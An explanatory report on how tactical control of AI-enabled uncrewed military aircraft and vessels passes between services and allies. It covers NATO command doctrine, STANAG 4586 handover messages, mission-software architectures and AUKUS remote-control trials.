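# Passing tactical control of AI-enabled military systems between units, services and nations

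## What does a commander receive with tactical control?

Tactical control is the limited authority to direct the local movements of a force that belongs to another unit, service or country while that force carries out a task it already has. An officer who holds it cannot discipline the force's members and does not supply the force. Armed forces depend on such arrangements whenever they fight together, because few governments will give a foreign general full authority over their troops, but someone still has to tell those troops where to go.

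Armed forces are now buying uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles that one organisation can own and another can direct, sometimes within a single mission. A prominent example is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed combat aircraft that carries out tasks set by a crewed aircraft or a command post without continuous steering. Because nobody is on board, its controller can in principle change in flight. The authority to give such a machine orders still comes from rules that armed forces wrote for ships, squadrons and battalions.

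"AI-enabled" here describes any uncrewed system, or any software that directs one, in which a model trained on data affects what the system does, such as how it finds a route, identifies objects or divides jobs among several aircraft. This excludes an ordinary autopilot that holds a height and a heading. The term is broader than "autonomous weapon", which governments have not agreed how to define, according to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026). NATO's stated policy is that clear human responsibility applies to weapons with AI applications, but it does not specify who is responsible when several countries share a weapon.

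### Degrees of authority

"Command" and "control" mean different things, though soldiers use them together as one phrase. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) defines command as the authority vested in a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is narrower, covering only part of what an organisation does, but it can extend to organisations that the commander does not normally command. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) adds that command is a human activity that carries personal responsibility, whereas a staff often exercises control on the commander's behalf. An officer can therefore control a force without commanding it, which is common in coalitions.

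NATO divides authority over forces into five main degrees. The highest is full command, a nation's complete authority over its own forces, which it never gives to an alliance. The four below it are operational command (OPCOM), operational control (OPCON), tactical command (TACOM) and tactical control (TACON). Administrative control (ADCON), which covers matters such as personnel and supply, is separate from these five. The table compares these with the American terms listed in Wikipedia's *Combatant command*.

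| NATO degree | Assign missions or tasks? | Reorganise or split the force? | Delegate further? | Discipline or supply it? | American term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full command | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the nation; an alliance gets only OPCOM or OPCON | Yes | No exact match; combatant command (COCOM) is the broadest, and its holder cannot delegate it |
| OPCOM | Yes, missions and tasks | Yes, may reassign forces | Yes, including TACOM and TACON | No | None listed |
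| OPCON | Yes, specific ones, usually limited by function, time or place | No, unless the nation agrees | Yes, including TACOM and TACON | No | OPCON; the parent unit keeps ADCON |
| TACOM | Tasks only, within a mission set from above | Not included | TACON only | No | None listed |
| TACON | No, directs movements for tasks already assigned | No | Not included | No | TACON; the parent unit keeps ADCON |
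| ADCON | No | Not for operations | Never to a NATO or coalition commander | Yes | ADCON |

The column on discipline and supply changes least from row to row. The pattern holds even within one country. The U.S. Army keeps administrative control of its units in Army channels and will not transfer it to another service, whoever has operational or tactical control. NATO allows one partial exception for supply. A nation may grant an allied commander "logistics control", which lets that commander prioritise and synchronise the work of logistics units, but the nation keeps authority over the stocks it owns unless it has agreed otherwise.

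NATO and the United States both use the term "tactical control" but define it slightly differently. NATO defines it as the "detailed and, usually, local direction and control of movements or manoeuvres" that assigned missions or tasks require. The American definition, which the online dictionary Multitran quotes from Joint Publication 1, describes an authority over forces, limited to detailed direction and control "within the operational area". A commander's tactical control is therefore confined to a defined area under the American definition, but is only "usually" local under NATO's.

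NATO and American doctrine may differ more in the degrees of authority next to tactical control. NATO separates the officer who sets tasks (TACOM) from the officer who directs a force in carrying them out (TACON). The American list has no tactical command, so an American officer could more easily assume that tactical control includes setting tasks. The two definitions alone do not show whether American officers read it that way, but because they could, an order passing "TACON" to a mixed force should state whether the holder may set new tasks.

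The distinction between tactical control and tactical command matters more for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) than for a crewed ship or a platoon. A CCA is designed to need little steering, so its user mostly gives it jobs, such as jamming a radar or searching a valley, which looks like tactical command in NATO's vocabulary. Jamming a particular radar can often be treated as a manoeuvre within a task the aircraft already has, but that depends on how broadly the task was written, and a pilot in combat has no time to interpret it. "Tactical control" may be the wrong name for what a pilot needs over a machine that largely steers itself.

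### How authority leaves a nation and comes back

NATO fights mostly with forces its members own, and it gets authority over them through what it calls a conditional transfer. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, issues an execution directive, or the nations make a specific arrangement. Each nation then transfers a defined degree of authority over its forces to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's commander for operations. The nation sets conditions, for instance on function, time and location. SACEUR decides who exercises that authority at lower levels.

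A nation usually transfers OPCOM or OPCON. Under OPCOM, SACEUR can use the forces anywhere in the assigned area of operations. Under OPCON, the forces serve only the strategic plan that the Council approved, and their structure must stay intact unless the nation agrees otherwise. Tactical control normally appears further down the chain of command, when a NATO commander who has received OPCOM or OPCON delegates part of that authority to a lower-level commander.

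Transferring authority moves it from one chain of command to another, while delegating authority passes it from a commander to a subordinate within the same chain. NATO's texts use these terms inconsistently. The definition of full command states that nations "delegate" operational command or control, although by the alliance's own distinction they transfer it. The difference matters because a commander who has delegated authority can intervene and take it back with an order down the chain. A nation that has transferred authority is outside the chain that now holds it, so it has to rely on the conditions it set beforehand and on the full command it kept.

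After the transfer, nobody can delegate more authority than they received. Suppose a nation transfers an aircraft for reconnaissance only, north of a certain river, until Friday. SACEUR cannot authorize the air commander to strike with it, the air commander cannot authorize a pilot to fly it south of the river, and on Saturday nobody in the NATO chain has any authority over it. Each commander down the chain may add limits but may not remove the nation's. Whoever delegates authority also remains responsible.

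Under the second rule, transferred personnel always remain under the full command of the nation that sent them and subject to its discipline and administrative regulations. National authorities may also restrict an allied commander's influence over maintenance, supply and movement. A contingent abroad therefore answers to two chains of command, one through the coalition and one to its own nation. The U.S. Army warns in its 2024 field manual on multinational operations that some contingents can contact their political leaders almost immediately from the operational area. This can ease coordination, but it can also cause friction when those leaders issue guidance directly to the troops.

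An uncrewed aircraft fits these rules awkwardly. It carries no personnel, and the people who remain under full command are the maintainers at the airfield, the crew at the owner's ground station and the engineers who look after the software, none of whom need to be near the officer with tactical control. NATO's principle of national ownership still applies to the aircraft itself, but responsibility for software updates is less clear. If retraining a recognition model counts as maintenance, it is a national responsibility and the officer with tactical control has no say in it, even though it may change how the aircraft behaves more than any order that officer gives.

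Nations also do not always agree on when to transfer authority. NATO wants them to do so as early as possible, in an assembly area or at the point where forces embark, and it leaves the training needed before transfer to each nation. According to the U.S. Army, the earlier a multinational force gains control, the more freedom it has to train and conduct operations. These procedures take time because they rely on plans, directives and staff work, and a pilot who takes over an aircraft in mid-air cannot wait for a government to transfer authority. Either the alliance's chain of command must already hold the authority and be able to delegate it, or the governments concerned must have agreed in advance on the circumstances in which it passes.

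### Why forces want to pass control at all

An air force could avoid much of this by giving each uncrewed aircraft one controller from take-off to landing. *Cockpit or Command Center*, written by an analyst and three American colonels at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the trade-off this would involve. A pilot sees the fight close up and can react at once. A command centre reacts more slowly, but it sees the whole campaign and can concentrate aircraft where they matter most. Which advantage is more useful depends on the mission.

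In the clearest example, a squadron of F-35 fighters and their CCAs are on a fighter sweep, a mission to seek out and destroy enemy aircraft. The command post learns that a squadron of advanced enemy fighters is heading for a high-value aircraft, such as a tanker or radar aircraft, hundreds of miles away, and that the friendly fighters there will probably be overwhelmed. The commander overrides the day's tasking order and sends the CCAs to protect the high-value aircraft. The F-35s continue the sweep at greater risk than planned. To the flight leader, this looks like losing escorts at a bad moment, and no pilot in the sweep would have had the information to make that choice. The reassignment works only if the CCAs can operate away from the flight leader.

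In the opposite case, a flight of two F-35s, each with four CCAs, meets more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed aircraft pull back and regroup. A command centre that had to approve each move would hinder the flight leader.

CSIS works through three fictional campaigns in this way and finds that the better controller depends on the mission. Control from the cockpit works better for sweeps against enemy fighters, while an air defence commander is better placed to defend a large area against missiles and aircraft. The command centre is the better controller for attacks on supply lines, except when aircraft are hunting for mobile targets whose positions aren't known in advance. For close air support, which means strikes near friendly troops, CSIS suggests that a soldier on the ground who directs aircraft might take control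 of the CCAs directly. An aircraft that changes mission in the air may therefore need a new controller, possibly from a different service.

The paper reasons from invented scenarios with an abstract enemy, and calls for war games and exercises to test that reasoning. It explains well why a commander would want to pass control in flight, but gives much weaker grounds for believing that crews could do it under fire. The tension it describes is familiar from NATO air operations, where the preferred method is centralised control with decentralised execution. One air commander keeps the authority to direct actions, so that competing users do not divide scarce aircraft into small groups. Subordinates on the scene carry the actions out, because no single person can follow everything at once and communications may fail. NATO regards decentralised execution as the best option for complex air campaigns.

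In an alliance, however, limits on the commander's authority can prevent CCAs from being diverted in this way. Suppose one ally provides the F-35s and the CCAs together as a single squadron under operational control (OPCON), which does not include the authority to employ parts of a unit separately. On a plain reading, the air commander could send the whole squadron to the high-value aircraft but not the CCAs alone, unless the ally had agreed to this beforehand or had transferred operational command instead. NATO keeps units whole for practical reasons such as supply and the dependence of one part on another. Those reasons have some force here, since a CCA may rely on its crewed partner for tasks or for a data link. But keeping the squadron whole also rules out the flexibility for which air forces want CCAs. Allies that intend to use CCAs as CSIS describes would do well to agree whether the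 commander may employ them separately before transferring any forces.

### Authority, technical control and knowledge

Everything so far concerns authority, the right to give orders. A new controller needs two other things before that right is of much use with an AI-enabled machine, and they are passed on in different ways.

Technical control is the ability to steer the machine, which requires a working data link, the right encryption keys and a control station whose software the vehicle accepts. It passes through a handover, a technical procedure in which one control station or crew gives up an uncrewed system and another takes it. NATO grades compatibility on a separate scale of interoperability levels. An order can give a pilot tactical control of an aircraft that the pilot's cockpit cannot communicate with, and a ground station can keep a working link to an aircraft after its crew has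 lost the right to use it.

Knowledge of how the software behaves is harder to define. It includes which version is installed, what data the developers trained it on, the conditions in which they tested it, and the mistakes it tends to make. A commander receives this knowledge only through documents, training and conversation.

With a crewed unit, much of the equivalent knowledge comes with the people. A company commander placed under a foreign brigade can report that the soldiers have never fought at night, or that half of the vehicles need repair, and the brigade commander can plan around it. NATO expects commanders to clearly understand the quality and number of their forces before they decide on command relationships. No one comes with an uncrewed aircraft to supply that understanding. The activities NATO uses to distinguish its degrees of authority are organising the force, assigning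 missions, delegating, coordinating movement and protection, and planning. None of them involves passing on what the owner or developer knows about a machine, so a transfer can be formally complete and correct without giving the receiving commander that knowledge.

A hypothetical case shows how far the three can be separated. Three allies are flying together under a NATO air commander. Nation A owns an armed uncrewed aircraft and has transferred operational control of it to the alliance. Nation B, A's partner in the programme, recently retrained the model the aircraft uses to recognise targets, using images B had collected. The aircraft takes off under the control of A's ground crew. An hour later, the air commander delegates tactical control of it to a fighter pilot from Nation C, who is leading the flight nearest to a new threat. A's ground crew releases the aircraft, and the pilot begins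 controlling it from the fighter's cockpit.

A still has full command over its ground crew and still owns and maintains the aircraft. The conditions it attached to the transfer still bind everyone below it. But if B delivered the retrained model as a finished file with a short note, A may know only that the new version passed B's tests. B knows the model best but has no authority over the aircraft. B's engineers also have no link to the aircraft and may not know that it is in the air.

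C's pilot has tactical control and, if the handover worked, technical control as well. Under NATO's definition of tactical control, the pilot may direct the aircraft's movements for its assigned task. The pilot may not send it on a different mission, pass it to a wingman from a fourth country or ask for the old version of the software back. The definition mentions movements and manoeuvres but not weapons. Permission to fire has to come from the assigned task and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when, where and how force may be used. It is also subject to any caveats, which are restrictions that A places on how a multinational commander may use its forces.

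Suppose the retrained model misclassifies a civilian lorry as a missile launcher. B's engineers might have predicted the error, because their images contained few lorries of that type, but they have no way to call the aircraft off. C's pilot can turn it away but has no particular reason to doubt the display. A could have forbidden the use of the new model in this area if it had known enough to write the condition. Attribution, the legal step of deciding which state the act belongs to, is a separate question that the degrees of command authority do not settle by themselves.

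Small changes to the facts change the problem. If B's test results reach C's squadron the day before, the pilot can decline to use the aircraft against vehicles in traffic. If the data link drops halfway through the handover, C's pilot holds tactical control of an aircraft that nobody is steering, and what happens next depends on what A and B programmed it to do when it loses contact.

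## How is an uncrewed system passed from one controller to another?

In the three-nation example, A's ground crew released an armed aircraft and a pilot from C took it over from a fighter cockpit. That works only if the cockpit and the aircraft can process each other's messages. For a long time, an uncrewed aircraft generally worked only with its own control station, because nations bought their aircraft separately, each with its own data link and message formats. NATO's remedy is STANAG 4586, a standardisation agreement on the interfaces between uncrewed aircraft, their control stations and the command networks that use their data.

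The handover sequence described here comes from a publicly available draft of Edition 3. NATO (2012) dates that edition 9 November 2012. A fourth edition followed in April 2017, with a companion document, AEP-84. The statement of aims and limits in NATO (2017) is almost identical to the older one, but the message numbers may differ, since Edition 3 renumbered nearly all the messages of its predecessor. It is unclear which text is in force today. One reseller lists NATO (2017), the second volume of AEP-84, as superseded in 2021 by AEP-97, while another lists the 2017 agreement itself as current. Allies would have to agree on an edition before they tried a handover. In Edition 3, every message carries the version number of the definitions it follows, so software can at least detect a mismatch.

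### The station, the interface and the module

A control station built to the standard has a core that stays the same whatever aircraft it controls. The core gives the operator displays, mission planning and controls, and exchanges a fixed set of messages through what NATO calls the data link interface. The vehicle-specific module sits between that interface and the aircraft, and works roughly like a printer driver. It translates the standard messages into commands for one type of aircraft, and translates the aircraft's replies back. The aircraft's manufacturer usually supplies the module.

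The module also handles time-critical functions. NATO sets no maximum delay for messages between the core station and the module, so the interface suits aircraft that keep themselves stable and need only occasional instructions. If an operator has to steer by hand in real time, the controls connect directly to the module and bypass the standard messages. An aircraft that largely flies itself is therefore easier to hand over in this respect.

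The module can sit in the aircraft, on the ground or partly in each. The choice matters for a coalition because, if the module is on the ground, every station that might take over the aircraft may need its own copy, which engineers have to integrate and validate beforehand. C's squadron cannot do that in the minutes after a new threat appears. If the aircraft handles the standard messages itself, and both sides use the data link that NATO specifies in a separate agreement, STANAG 7085, C's station needs no extra module. The station can be in another aircraft, such as in a fighter cockpit.

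A handover also requires compatible encryption, which STANAG 4586 does not specify. NATO refers users who need encryption to other groups' work on a common standard. Two allies could therefore both comply with STANAG 4586 and still be unable to connect because one of them had not been given the encryption keys.

### Five levels of interoperability

NATO grades what a station can do with another force's aircraft on a scale of five levels of interoperability (LOI).

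| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the aircraft's sensor data indirectly, through another system |
| 2 | Receive the sensor data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera, a radar or weapons |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft in flight, but not its launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

In Edition 3, the levels are independent of one another, although their numbering suggests that each builds on the one below. A station that flies the aircraft and points its camera is using Levels 3 and 4 together. Two stations can share an aircraft, with one flying it and the other running a sensor, but they cannot both control the same payload at once. From Level 3 upwards, a station may have permission to monitor but not to control.

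Weapons commands belong to Level 3, with the rest of the payload. This fits NATO's definition of tactical control, which leaves weapons out. A could let C's pilot fly the aircraft at Level 4 while A's own crew kept control of the weapons at Level 3. However, under the rules for payloads, a station that controls the aircraft can displace another station from a payload by requesting control of it. To lend control of the aircraft's movements but keep control of its weapons, A would need another safeguard, such as a module that rejects such a request from C's station.

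The common messages do not cover every function the levels describe. Edition 3 has none for electronic warfare payloads, so an order to jam a radar would have to be sent in a format specific to that aircraft. Level 5 has no dedicated messages because launch and recovery differ too much between aircraft. Apart from a few basic flight modes, those functions run through the vehicle-specific module. The simplest arrangement is therefore for the owner's crew to launch and land the aircraft and for the receiving crew to control it in between.

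### The handover, message by message

NATO's glossary defines two terms for passing control. "Aircraft handover" is the transfer of control from one controlling authority to another. "Handover" alone is the passing of control from one control station to another, or the transfer of control over the data link. The messages described below carry out only the second.

C's station first broadcasts Message #1, the authorisation request, to find the aircraft. The message includes the station's identification number, which begins with a code for its country. If the number belongs to an authorised station, the module answers with Message #2, the authorisation response, once for each aircraft or payload that it could control. Somebody must therefore have authorised C's station beforehand, but NATO's text does not specify whether that decision belongs to the owner's government, the air commander or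 the technician who configures the module.

C's station can then request the aircraft's configuration, and can do so before control passes. The module's replies list the commands and reports that the aircraft supports, their minimum and maximum values, and the thresholds at which the display should show a warning. This prevents C's pilot from seeing controls that the aircraft doesn't support, and is probably the most useful preparation the standard offers.

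The transfer uses Messages #1 and #2 again. While A's station is in control, the module must deny an ordinary request from any other station, so A's crew first releases the aircraft by sending Message #1 with one field set to "relinquish/handoff". C's station then sends a Message #1 with that field set to "request". Other fields specify the level, whether the request is for control or only monitoring, and whether it concerns the aircraft or one of its payloads. The module replies with a Message #2 that grants control, and a Message #3 identifies the aircraft by its owning country, tail number, current mission and call sign.

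Under these rules, there is an interval in which A has released control and C does not yet have it. It should normally be short, but NATO allows up to two seconds just for an authorisation request to get from the operator's input to the station's output. The network protocol also does not guarantee that a message arrives, so stations have to request an acknowledgement to confirm that it did.

An aircraft with a single directional antenna cannot point it at two distant stations at once. For this case, NATO provides a message that coordinates the change of data link, and the authorisation request has a field that makes the transfer wait for that message. Another message reports the status of the handover.

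When one crew relieves another by voice, the incoming crew normally confirms that it has taken over and understands the situation. Messages #1 and #2 include no such confirmation, so the module grants control without C's pilot confirming anything about the aircraft's condition or task. Message #1 also has no field for A's crew to name C's station as its successor, so another authorised station might receive the aircraft if it sent its request first. The crews have to prevent that by agreeing over the radio who takes the aircraft and when.

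C's station can also take control without waiting for A to release it, by setting the same field to "override". According to NATO's description of Message #2, only in this case need the module not deny a second station. The description of Message #1 adds that an override displaces the current station only if that station is not asserting override itself. If C's station took the aircraft by override and kept asserting it, A's station might therefore be unable to recover its own aircraft in the same way. Neither message has a field for the degree of command authority behind a request, so the module cannot distinguish an owner reclaiming its aircraft from an ally who has selected the wrong option.

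If the data link fails, nobody controls the aircraft, and it follows an emergency recovery plan that an operator selected during mission planning, such as a pre-programmed route to a recovery point. NATO calls the plan's instructions "rules of safety", and they vary in how far they prioritise the emergency over completing the mission. C's pilot starts with whichever plan A's crew chose. It is also unclear who is in control once the signal returns. Under Message #1, a station keeps control of an aircraft until it breaks the connection, relinquishes control or loses it to an override, and an accidental loss of signal does not clearly fall under any of these.

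### What compliance leaves out

NATO states in both Edition 3 and the 2017 text that compliance with the agreement "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". It notes that the agreement does not cover how proficient the operators of the aircraft or its sensors must be, or define the concept of operations, the agreed plan for who uses the aircraft, for what and how. Levels 3 to 5 assume that such a plan already exists for use of the aircraft by a unit other than the one responsible for it.

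This assumption covers most of what makes a transfer between nations difficult. A concept of operations would have to settle when C's pilot may request the aircraft, who may override whom, and which recovery plan applies after the transfer. If the allies have not written one, their equipment can still exchange the messages successfully, which could easily make the allies seem ready when they are not.

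C's pilot may be an expert in the fighter but have only a few hours of simulator time with A's aircraft. NATO writes that the core station should let a "qualified" operator control different types of aircraft, but when it drafted Edition 3, no common standard defined "qualified". NATO considered a minimum level of proficiency necessary for each aircraft and level of interoperability, but placed it outside the agreement's scope.

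Air safety rules add a third condition. NATO assumes that regulators will require certification of any system that combines one nation's aircraft with another's control station, and expects that they can certify likely pairings in advance. A pairing improvised during a campaign would not have that certificate.

NATO's *Conformance Test Criteria for AEP-84* (2017) sets out how to show that a control station or its components conform to the agreement at a given level, and provides for a list of conforming systems from which operating forces can choose. The accompanying design advice, NATO's *Implementation Guidelines for AEP-84* (2017), draws on a prototype station that Canada's defence ministry funded and on similar work by industry. Both documents deal with equipment, so a station can pass the tests even if the crews who will use it have never practised a handover.

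### When the controller sets tasks instead of waypoints

The messages described so far transfer the ability to send commands. The commands that the previous controller has already sent determine what else the new controller takes on.

When an aircraft follows waypoints, the new controller mainly inherits a route, which the new station can download. However, one setting in the standard keeps the aircraft at an altitude and speed entered by hand only until the next waypoint, when it reverts to the values stored in the route. A pilot who took over shortly before that waypoint would see the aircraft climb or slow down without having ordered it to. The aircraft reports this setting to the station, so a pilot who knows to check can find out in time.

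An aircraft that accepts tasks can keep many more instructions from its previous controller after a handover. Edition 3 provides for this through what NATO calls activities. The aircraft performs an activity with the identification number zero immediately. Any other number marks the activity as part of a set of goals, behaviours and constraints. Suppose A's crew wants the aircraft to switch on its radar after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9. The station sends the activity, then the two constraints, then a message marking the end of the list. The aircraft reports separately whether it can satisfy each constraint, and also reports the status of the activity. It sends new reports if conditions change during the flight and it will now skip something it had planned or do something it had ruled out.

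If C's pilot takes over at waypoint 2, the radar comes on a few minutes later under C's control but on A's instructions. Everyone may want that, but it could also reveal C's fighters to an enemy A's crew had not expected to be there. C's station can request the status of the activities, so the pilot can learn that one is pending. The constraints are harder to recover, because NATO's message table lists them as sent by the controlling station and does not mark them as available from the aircraft on request. A station that had monitored the shared network from the beginning would have them, but one that joined late would probably depend on A's crew to explain them.

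The U.S. Navy tested a form of tasking in September 2026, during Gray Flag 2026 in California. Navy personnel built a mission plan that specified what the aircraft should do and when, sent it to an MQ-20 Avenger standing in for a future autonomous aircraft, and watched the aircraft carry it out (Ceder, 2026). Ceder describes no change of controller, so the test provides little evidence about handover. It does suggest that tasking may have one advantage for handover, because a second controller could open and read the plan file, whereas much of what a crew intends when it steers by waypoints exists only in the crew's heads.

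Tasking also makes it harder to see whether a handover has gone well. A pilot who takes over an aircraft on a route can check within seconds that it turns when commanded, but one who takes over a search of a valley may have to wait much longer to find out whether the onboard software interprets the search area as the pilot does. On a CCA, that software may come from a different company than the one that built the aircraft.

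### Mission software from a different supplier

The U.S. Air Force buys flight software and mission autonomy software separately for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and carries out manoeuvres, while mission autonomy software plans how to perform a task. Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, quotes Air Force Colonel John Dayton on this approach, which the service calls "mission autonomy sold separately". The approach depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the government owns so that no single manufacturer controls the interface between an aircraft and its mission software.

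According to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a consortium that includes the Air Force developed A-GRA to standardise interfaces and reference code, along with a development kit that software companies use to write specific behaviours. The aircraft's manufacturer remains responsible for integrating the mission software with the flight software. According to ExecutiveGov, the aim is autonomy software that can move between types of aircraft.

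The Air Force has tested this on both of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) prototypes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (February 2026) reported that software from Collins and Shield AI had been installed on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* pairs Collins with the YFQ-42 and Shield AI with the YFQ-44, and states that the two software companies have begun semi-autonomous flight testing with the manufacturers. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) presents the work as a demonstration that several companies can supply hardware and software for the same programme. That conclusion seems fair, although running one supplier's software on each aircraft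 is a weaker test than running two suppliers' software on the same aircraft.

Northrop Grumman has come closer to the stronger test. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes a flight of the company's Model 437 aircraft under Hivemind, Shield AI's mission software. The aircraft flew a combat air patrol and manoeuvres to engage a target, then switched back to Northrop's own software, Prism. The account implies that the switch happened in flight.

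A-GRA standardises the interface between an aircraft and its mission software, whereas STANAG 4586 standardises the interface between the aircraft and its control station. An air force could replace the software without changing the crew in control, or the reverse. Replacing the software is therefore not a handover in the sense used so far, and doing it successfully is no evidence that control can pass from one crew to another.

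Changing an aircraft's software does, however, affect the handover of control. If another crew had taken over the Model 437 late in that flight, it would have received the same aircraft as an hour earlier, but with different software choosing its manoeuvres. Experience with one version might mislead a pilot about the other. As mission software becomes easier to exchange, a controller can infer less from the type of aircraft, and it becomes more important for the handover to cover the software.

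### What the new controller needs to know

The table shows the state information C's pilot would need when taking over and how much of it the Edition 3 messages carry. The right-hand column lists what would have to come from orders, briefings or the other crew.

| State to be passed | What the messages carry | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Position and movement | Position, speed, heading and flight mode | Why the aircraft is there |
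| Fuel | Energy remaining and rate of use | The reserve that the owner wants kept for the return |
| Weapons and sensors | Status of stores and payloads | Whether the pilot may use them, and against what |
| Tasks still running | Route, waypoints and status of activities | The purpose of each task and the conditions attached to it |
| Permissions | Level of interoperability, and control or monitoring only | Rules of engagement, caveats, and limits of time and area |
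| Lost-link behaviour | Depends on the aircraft and its module | Which recovery plan applies, and whether it is still safe |
| Software and model version | Aircraft type, design block and configuration number | Versions of the mission software and its models, test results and known errors |

The messages best convey physical facts that change from second to second, which is sensible because no crew could read out an aircraft's position fast enough to be useful. They convey permissions less well, because the "control" that the module grants is only technical and carries none of the limits that A's government has set.

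Lost-link behaviour is a more surprising gap, because a link is especially likely to fail during a handover. NATO treats the lost-link strategy as a function specific to each aircraft, along with some of the data that crews need for the handover. The core station can show this information on special panels, which the module supplies much as a website supplies pages to a browser. But under NATO's procedure, the station obtains control of the aircraft before it requests those panels. If the recovery plan appears only there, C's pilot first sees it after taking over. By then the recovery route that A's crew chose before take-off may lead through airspace full of C's aircraft. A short briefing before the release would solve this, and the concept of operations would have to require it.

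The standard's fields for aircraft type, design block, configuration and version are not designed to show whether B has retrained the recognition model since last week. Messages #1 to #3 include the aircraft's type and the manufacturer's design block. A further message gives a configuration number, which the module uses to look up such things as the aircraft's weight and balance. The version number in every message refers to the message format.

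A manufacturer could close part of the gap without waiting for a new edition. NATO reserves a range of message numbers for private use, and the special panels can display whatever the manufacturer chooses, so A could show the software and model versions on C's screen. But a version number would be of little use to a pilot who had not seen B's test results for that version before take-off.

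## Which transfers between services and nations have been demonstrated?

The standards described so far would let a crew take over another country's uncrewed aircraft in flight, but there is no clear public case of a crew doing this with a combat aircraft. The closest cases are at sea, where Australian, British and American crews have reported controlling each other's vessels in trials since 2024.

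A trial demonstrates a transfer only if one crew directed a system that belonged to another service or country. Many announcements that sound like transfers don't meet this standard. Often, allies have shown only that one country's equipment works with another's, for instance that a British submarine can fire an American torpedo, or that one command post can display data from several nations' drones. Such trials show that the interfaces are compatible, but each machine can stay with the crew that already had it. Other announcements describe agreements or plans. Even when a trial does demonstrate a transfer, reports rarely state what authority the crew had over the system.

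### Control at sea between AUKUS crews

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed in 2021. Its second part, Pillar II, covers technologies such as AI and autonomous vehicles. Under Pillar II, the three navies run a series of exercises called Maritime Big Play to learn how to use each other's uncrewed systems.

Three of these trials involved remote control across great distances. The Royal Navy (2024) reported the first, which took place at the REPMUS exercise in Portugal. A later Royal Navy report (2024) and an Australian Department of Defence overview describe the second, Autonomous Warrior. *AUKUS partners make waves acoustic communication testing* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025) describes the third.

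| Trial | Systems and owners | Who controlled them | What the accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPMUS, September 2024 | Vessels in Australia, owners not named | Personnel from the three navies, at a command centre in Portugal | Which vessels, and which crew gave them up |
| Autonomous Warrior, October 2024 | Systems from all three countries, near Jervis Bay in Australia and off the US coast | Operators in the US for those near Jervis Bay, and operators at Jervis Bay for those off the US coast | Which crew took which system, and on what authority |
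| Talisman Sabre, July 2025 | Excalibur, a British uncrewed submarine in British waters | An operating centre in Australia, then the UK | The operators' nationality, and what they could order |

Autonomous Warrior offers the best evidence that control passed in more than one direction. The Royal Navy tested Strike Net there, which let British operators control American and Australian equipment, and let American and Australian operators control British equipment. Strike Net connects partners' assets to a nation's own command network, according to Naval News' *Australia, United Kingdom, United States Tout Drone Networks At Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024).

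None of these accounts names a vehicle whose control was transferred. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II in action at Exercise Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024) lists four Australian systems at the exercise, including the Ghost Shark underwater vehicle and the Bluebottle surface vessel, but does not mention foreign control of any of them. The Royal Navy reports that all three nations analysed Bluebottle's data, which would be Level 1 or 2 on NATO's scale of interoperability. Neither level involves control.

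It is also uncertain how much the owners gave up. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Two Senior Defense Officials Host a Background Briefing on AUKUS Pillar II* (2024), one official describes the roughly 30 systems as industry systems rather than existing deployed equipment, though partners had already made some of them operational. A company that lends a prototype for a three-week trial risks much less than a navy that lends a vessel it depends on in a war. The official called the result a "proof of concept" and said routine use would need agreed tactics, techniques and procedures. STANAG 4586 also leaves allies to work out similar procedures themselves.

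The shared technology was also unfinished. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024) describes the American Common Control System, which works with several types of uncrewed vehicle, as a step towards a future AUKUS-wide version. Sixteen months later, Naval Today's *AUKUS partners to turbocharge development of robotic, autonomous systems in 2026* (2026) still listed a shared approach to command-and-control software, a common baseline for autonomy and a joint environment for simulated tests among the year's goals. So in 2024, crews were probably connecting separate national control systems. This can work well for a trial, but engineers need time to repeat it with each new vehicle.

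The Excalibur trial would be the clearest of the three, but accounts differ on who controlled the submarine. The Australian department reported that Australia had shown it could transfer "mission control" of the submarine back to the UK from Jervis Bay, which implies that Australia had it first. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that a centre in Australia controlled Excalibur from more than 10,000 miles away, but did not give the operators' nationality. The text of UK Defence Journal's *Australia controls UK submarine from 10000 miles away* (2025) does not give it either, despite the headline. Barton writes in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy* that Royal Navy operators controlled the submarine. Defence Connect's *ADF, Royal Navy remotely operate uncrewed underwater vehicle in key milestone* describes a joint effort by the Australian Defence Force and the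 Royal Navy.

Australian sailors probably passed control of Excalibur to British sailors, which would make this a transfer between nations, but the evidence is not conclusive. British sailors at Jervis Bay may instead have passed control to colleagues at home, in which case only the control station changed. The Australian account supports the first reading and deserves more weight, since it comes from one of the two governments and describes an actual transfer. A Royal Navy commodore also said that the trial helped Britain to operate uncrewed systems "interchangeably with Australia".

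"Mission control" is not one of the degrees of authority in NATO or American doctrine, so it is unclear whether whoever held it at Jervis Bay could give Excalibur a new task or only start and stop one that British staff had already loaded. The accounts leave out how long the transfer took, what the submarine would have done if the link had failed, and whether earlier attempts went wrong. A success with Excalibur is also weak evidence that handovers would work in air combat, because a submarine following a plan underwater can usually wait for its next instruction, while an aircraft in a dogfight cannot.

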